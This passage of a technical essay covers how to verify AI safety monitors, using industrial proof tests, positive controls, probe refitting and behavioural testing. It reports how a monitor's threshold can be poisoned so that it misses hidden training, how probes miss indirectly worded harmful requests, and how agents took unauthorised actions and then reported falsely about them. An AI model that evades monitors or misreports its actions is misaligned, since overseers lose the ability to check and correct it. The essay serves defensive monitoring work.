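Logs may already show whether anything happened that should have triggered the component. Suppose such demands arrive at random, two a week on average, and a working component responds to 90% of them. The chance that it stays quiet for a given period is e^(−0.9n), where n is the expected number of demands in that period. A working component would then be quiet on 77% of days and in 17% of weeks, but in fewer than one in a thousand four-week periods. A quiet day is therefore very weak evidence of a fault, but a quiet month almost rules out a lack of demands as the explanation.

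The count of demands on the safety function has to come from something other than the quiet monitor, such as user complaints or a human review of randomly chosen conversations. Even if there were many demands, the monitor may be quiet because the function is controlling the system well. A working thermostat's error, for example, stays near zero through a whole winter of demands. For a component of that kind, the engineer should look at the controller's output instead of the error.

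Some safety systems face demands too rarely for counting to help. Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, consider industrial systems that act at most once a year, and in practice often only once in 10 to 10,000 years. Such a system is quiet almost all the time whether it works or not, so engineers have to create artificial demands to test it.

### Proof tests

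The international standard IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a machine. It grades systems that act only on demand by their average probability of failing when needed. The lowest of the four grades allows between one failure in 10 demands and one in 100, and the highest allows between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 (Carrone, 2016, *Controls and Machine Protection Systems*).

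The most worrying faults are dangerous undetected failures, which disable the protection without any outward sign. Engineers look for them with proof tests, which exercise the system at regular intervals. According to Carrone, a proof test should cover the sensors, the logic, the trip points, the alarms and every path through any redundant parts. It should also confirm that the system still works after the test.

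Proof tests miss some faults, so Brissaud and Oliveira divide dangerous failures into those that diagnostics detect at once, those that only a proof test reveals, and those that only a real demand reveals. If failures occur at a constant low rate λ and stay hidden until the end of a period T, the average probability that one is present is about λT/2.

In one case, a device has 1.35 dangerous failures per million hours that diagnostics miss. A proof test every six months finds 90% of these, and the rest can stay hidden for the eight years that the analysis covers. The approximate probability that the device fails when needed is 0.27% from failures the test can find and 0.47% from those it cannot. Nearly two thirds of the risk comes from the tenth of the failures that the test misses. Testing twice as often would lower the total only from 0.74% to 0.61%, while a six-monthly test that found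 every failure would lower it to 0.30%.

A complete test is not always possible. *Politiques de Tests Partiels & Systèmes de Sécurité* (2010), a French paper on partial testing, notes that a test is only complete under real conditions, and that creating those conditions can cause more danger than the test prevents. A complete test of a sprinkler system, for example, would require starting a fire. Language models are easier to test in this respect, because an engineer can send one a harmful request and discard the answer.

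The hardware calculation only partly applies to language models. A constant failure rate suits devices that break at random, but Carrone notes that software does not wear out and that all its faults come from its specification or design. A monitor on a model usually breaks because somebody changed the model, the input format or the threshold, so it makes sense to test it after each such change as well as at fixed intervals.

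### Positive controls

For a monitor, the equivalent of a proof test is a positive control, a known dangerous case that should set it off. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) shows both how useful such a control can be and how it can mislead. Its monitor tracks computing hardware rather than the inside of a language model. It is meant for agreements in which an operator declares what its AI chips are doing and an inspector checks that they are not secretly training a model.

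Kimpson clamped a sensor to the power supply of one chip and recorded the current it drew. The monitor learned only from recordings of permitted work (idling, reading prompts and generating text). It scored each five-second stretch by how much it differed from that work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score that 95% of stretches stayed below in separate recordings of permitted work. The monitor detected all 188 episodes in which an operator alternated training with permitted work, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

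Kimpson then spoiled the recordings in several ways. In one version, the monitor learned only from text generation, but the recordings used to set the threshold also included idling. It gave idling high scores, which raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786, above the scores of real training. The monitor therefore missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no false alarms, so an inspector who judged it by its behaviour on permitted work would have thought it slightly better than the original.

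A positive control exposes this fault. When Kimpson tested the monitors on undisguised training, the working monitor flagged 100% of it and the spoiled one flagged 0.17%.

The same control did not reveal a different fault. The monitor learned from the correct recordings, but Kimpson added 18 stretches of training to the 340 stretches that set the threshold, as a dishonest operator might. These made up 5% of the total, which is the share that the rule allows above the threshold, so the threshold rose into the range of scores that training receives. The monitor then missed all of one run in which training and permitted work shared the chip, but still flagged more than 99.66% of the undisguised training.

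Kimpson concludes that a control must be as close to permitted work as the hidden work it represents is. The experiments used one chip and one small model, and the operator did not adapt its disguises to the monitor. But the same problem can arise with language models. Karne's linear probe fired on nearly all bluntly worded harmful requests but on fewer than half of the indirectly worded ones, so an engineer who used only blunt requests as controls would have found little wrong with it.

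### Updating after a control

In the invented company with 1,000 systems, 615 had a quiet component at an arbitrary moment, and 45 of those 615 (7.3%) had failed. Suppose the engineers send a positive control to each of the 615. As before, a component stays quiet during a demand in 90% of failed systems and 10% of working ones, so a second quiet reading has a likelihood ratio of 9 for failure, and a response has a ratio of 1/9.

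| Reading on the control | Failed systems | Working systems | Share that have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet again | 40.5 | 57 | 42% |
| Responds | 4.5 | 513 | 0.9% |

One control can raise or lower the estimate substantially. However, the calculation assumes that the two readings are independent once we know whether the system works. For example, it assumes that a working system that was quiet the first time is no more likely than other working systems to be quiet the second time.

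A broken readout violates this assumption because it is quiet every time. Suppose that in both failed and working systems, every component that is quiet during a demand is permanently quiet. The original 615 then included all 95 working systems of this kind, along with 45 failed ones. After a quiet control, the probability of failure is 45 out of 140, or 32%, the same as if the engineers had never taken the first reading. Repeating an identical control adds little for the same reason. A different kind of control, or a different readout, is more likely to give new evidence.

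### Refitting the readout

If a monitor stays quiet on a control, the readout may no longer fit the model, or the model may no longer produce the signal. The engineer can tell these apart by training a new probe on the current activations, as Duan did. If the new probe works, the old readout no longer fit the model. If it does no better than chance on fresh examples, that layer probably no longer carries the signal in a form that a linear probe can read.

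A new probe that scores well on a test set may still be a poor monitor in use. Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, a set of tasks for judging internal readouts by the decisions they lead to, recommends four checks before anyone credits an internal safety signal:

1. Does the model's output already contain enough information?
2. Does a classifier that reads only the input do as well?
3. Is the signal still present when nobody asks the model for a verdict?
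4. Does the monitor work at the rate of attacks, with the review budget and on the groups of cases that it will meet in use?

The first two checks may give the engineer a simpler monitor. In one of Erramilli's experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct read requests to a workspace assistant, half of which exceeded the user's permissions. A controller blocked the 10% of requests with the highest scores and sent the next 10% for review. One probe separated permitted from forbidden requests perfectly (AUC 1), but it did not account for how much harm each request could do. The controller therefore used some of its limited blocks and reviews on minor violations and let more serious ones through.

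Multiplying the probe's score by the severity of the request lowered the AUC to 0.954 but cut the average loss from 3.33 to 2.16. Multiplying a score from the model's own output by severity cut the loss to 1.74. That was almost exactly the best possible with this budget, so the controller did not need the probe.

The same experiment shows why the fourth check matters when a monitor is quiet. The probe ranked requests perfectly within each combination of operation and prompt format, but its scores were on a different scale in each, and the controller used one cutoff for all of them. Where both the operation and the format were new, the activation monitor caught only 29% of the forbidden requests, compared with 70% for the model's output. Checking the AUC of each combination separately would not have revealed the problem, but a positive control from each could have.

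Erramilli applied the third check to monitors that look for hidden backdoors in code. In a simulation, 1% of programs contained a backdoor and the controller could inspect 2% of all programs. One probe read activations from a prompt that asked for a verdict on the code, and the other from a neutral prompt.

| Model | Average backdoors missed, verdict prompt | Average backdoors missed, neutral prompt |
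|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.0 | 6.6 |

The better position for the probe differed even between two models from the same family, so an engineer who refits a probe for a new model should also reconsider where to place it. Because these attackers did not know about the monitors, the results do not show how well any of the probes would resist someone trying to evade them.

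### Perturbing and ablating the component

After confirming that the signal has changed, the engineer can run two tests to find out whether the change matters. A necessity check on the earlier version of the model shows whether its behaviour depended on the component, and steering the new version shows whether the component still has the same effect.

An average effect can hide failures on some prompts. Suppose removing one component lowers a refusal score by 1 on every prompt, while removing another lowers it by 2 on half the prompts and doesn't change it on the rest. Both removals lower the score by 1 on average, but if refusal fails after a drop of 1.5, only the second causes failures.

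Erramilli found a similar difference when choosing which attention heads to remove from GPT-2 Small. The aim was to lower the model's preference for the correct name by a set amount on each prompt. Even someone who knew the exact average effect of every option would have chosen the best one in only 3 of 30 cases, because the effects varied so much between prompts. An engineer should therefore record each ablation's result for every prompt, especially the most dangerous ones.

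Perturbation can also show whether a quiet error signal comes from good control. Erramilli analysed a controller that repeatedly corrects a model until a readout reaches its target. After T corrections, the true error is

true error = pᵀ × r − m − ρ × (1 − pᵀ) × r

Here r is the error the readout showed at the start, and p is the fraction of it that remains after each correction. m is how far the true value started above the readout, and ρ is how much more strongly, in relative terms, the true value responds to a correction than the readout does.

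If r is 1, p is 0.5 and T is 10, the readout shows an error of only 0.001. But with m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, the true value is about 0.3 above its target, so the control has failed even though the error signal is quiet. Erramilli tested the formula on 12 small transformers, where it holds only approximately. Its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual final errors and had the right sign in 96% of cases.

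An engineer can estimate ρ by making small changes and measuring the true response. These changes cannot reveal the offset m, because a readout with a constant offset still moves by the right amount. To find m, the engineer needs an independent measurement of the true value, which for a safety function means looking at behaviour.

### Testing outward behaviour

The most direct test is to present the system with many dangerous situations and count the unsafe responses. It usually also takes the most work, because someone has to write varied situations and judge the responses. If a system fails in a fraction p of these situations, the chance that it handles n independent ones without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a test of n situations finds no failures, setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence limit on p of about 3/n, known as the rule of three.

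If a system gives no unsafe response in 300 demands, an engineer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. One failure in 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%. The highest safety grade requires less than one failure in 10,000 demands, and an engineer would need about 30,000 demands without a failure to show this with the same confidence.

Testing a model on 300 harmful requests can outweigh a good deal of internal evidence. A model that had begun to answer 5% of such requests would refuse all 300 only about twice in ten million tests. Even if a quiet control had raised the probability of such a failure to 42%, 300 refusals would make it negligible.

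That conclusion holds only for demands of the kind tested. Karne's model refused nearly all of the bluntest harmful requests but answered about half of the indirect ones, so a good result on blunt requests would have given no assurance about indirect ones. The demands must also be independent, because three hundred paraphrases of ten requests may amount to little more than ten demands.

Testing agents, which act through tools over many steps, takes more care. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) uses pairs of test tasks that differ only in one fact, such as a line in a policy, that determines whether an action is authorised. The engineer can then compare the readout and the behaviour with and without a demand on the safety function. The readout flagged 84% to 98% of violations, depending on the model, and 7% to 14% of the same actions when they were authorised.

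The four models took the unauthorised action in 2% to 13% of runs after reading the decisive fact. A model with a 2% rate would pass a test of 100 independent tasks about 13% of the time, so a small test could easily miss the problem. Fayyazi and colleagues also found that preventing a violation at one step often only postponed it, so they followed each run for several more steps.

Fayyazi and colleagues identified violations from the record of actions in the test environment because the agents did not reliably report what they had done. When one model committed a violation after the decisive fact, 71% of its reports were false.

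### Acting before the cause is known

An engineer often has to decide whether to keep a system running before all these tests are complete. That decision depends on the costs as well as the probability of failure. Suppose that missing a failure costs 50 times as much as halting a working system. If p is the probability of failure, halting is the cheaper choice when

50 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

This is true when p is greater than 1/51, or about 2%. At 7.3%, the company should therefore halt a quiet system if it can do nothing else, although the system is very probably working. A cheap test can improve on that choice. The table compares three policies for the 615 quiet systems and expresses costs as multiples of the cost of one needless halt. It assumes that halting a failed system prevents the whole loss.

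| Policy | Needless halts | Missed failures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all of them running | 0 | 45 | 2,250 |
| Halt all of them | 570 | 0 | 570 |
| Halt those that are quiet on the control | 57 | 4.5 | 282 |

Using the control costs half as much as the better of the other two policies, because a response lowers the probability of failure to 0.9%, below the threshold for halting, while a quiet reading leaves it far above that threshold.

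Engineers design some protection systems to shut down a dangerous machine when a signal or power is lost. In *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, Sakharov (2026) describes how this works at the Large Hadron Collider, where each particle beam can store 362 megajoules. A credible fault in a protection system must not silently leave in place permission for an operation that depends on that system. The beam may circulate only while every required system sends a permit signal, and if one of these signals disappears, the interlock removes the beam. Carrone describes the same principle for power supplies, where a loss of electricity triggers the shutdown.

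A company could apply the rule to a language model by giving it permission to run that expires unless its monitor has recently passed a suitable set of controls. OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations of July 2026, which ran with the monitors for misaligned behaviour switched off, could not have started under such a rule. The rule could also cause frequent unnecessary shutdowns, which Sakharov warns can hide genuine faults. In the invented company, 58% of the systems halted after a quiet control would still be working, so the engineers should record each halt as a loss of assurance until a test of behaviour shows whether the system has failed.
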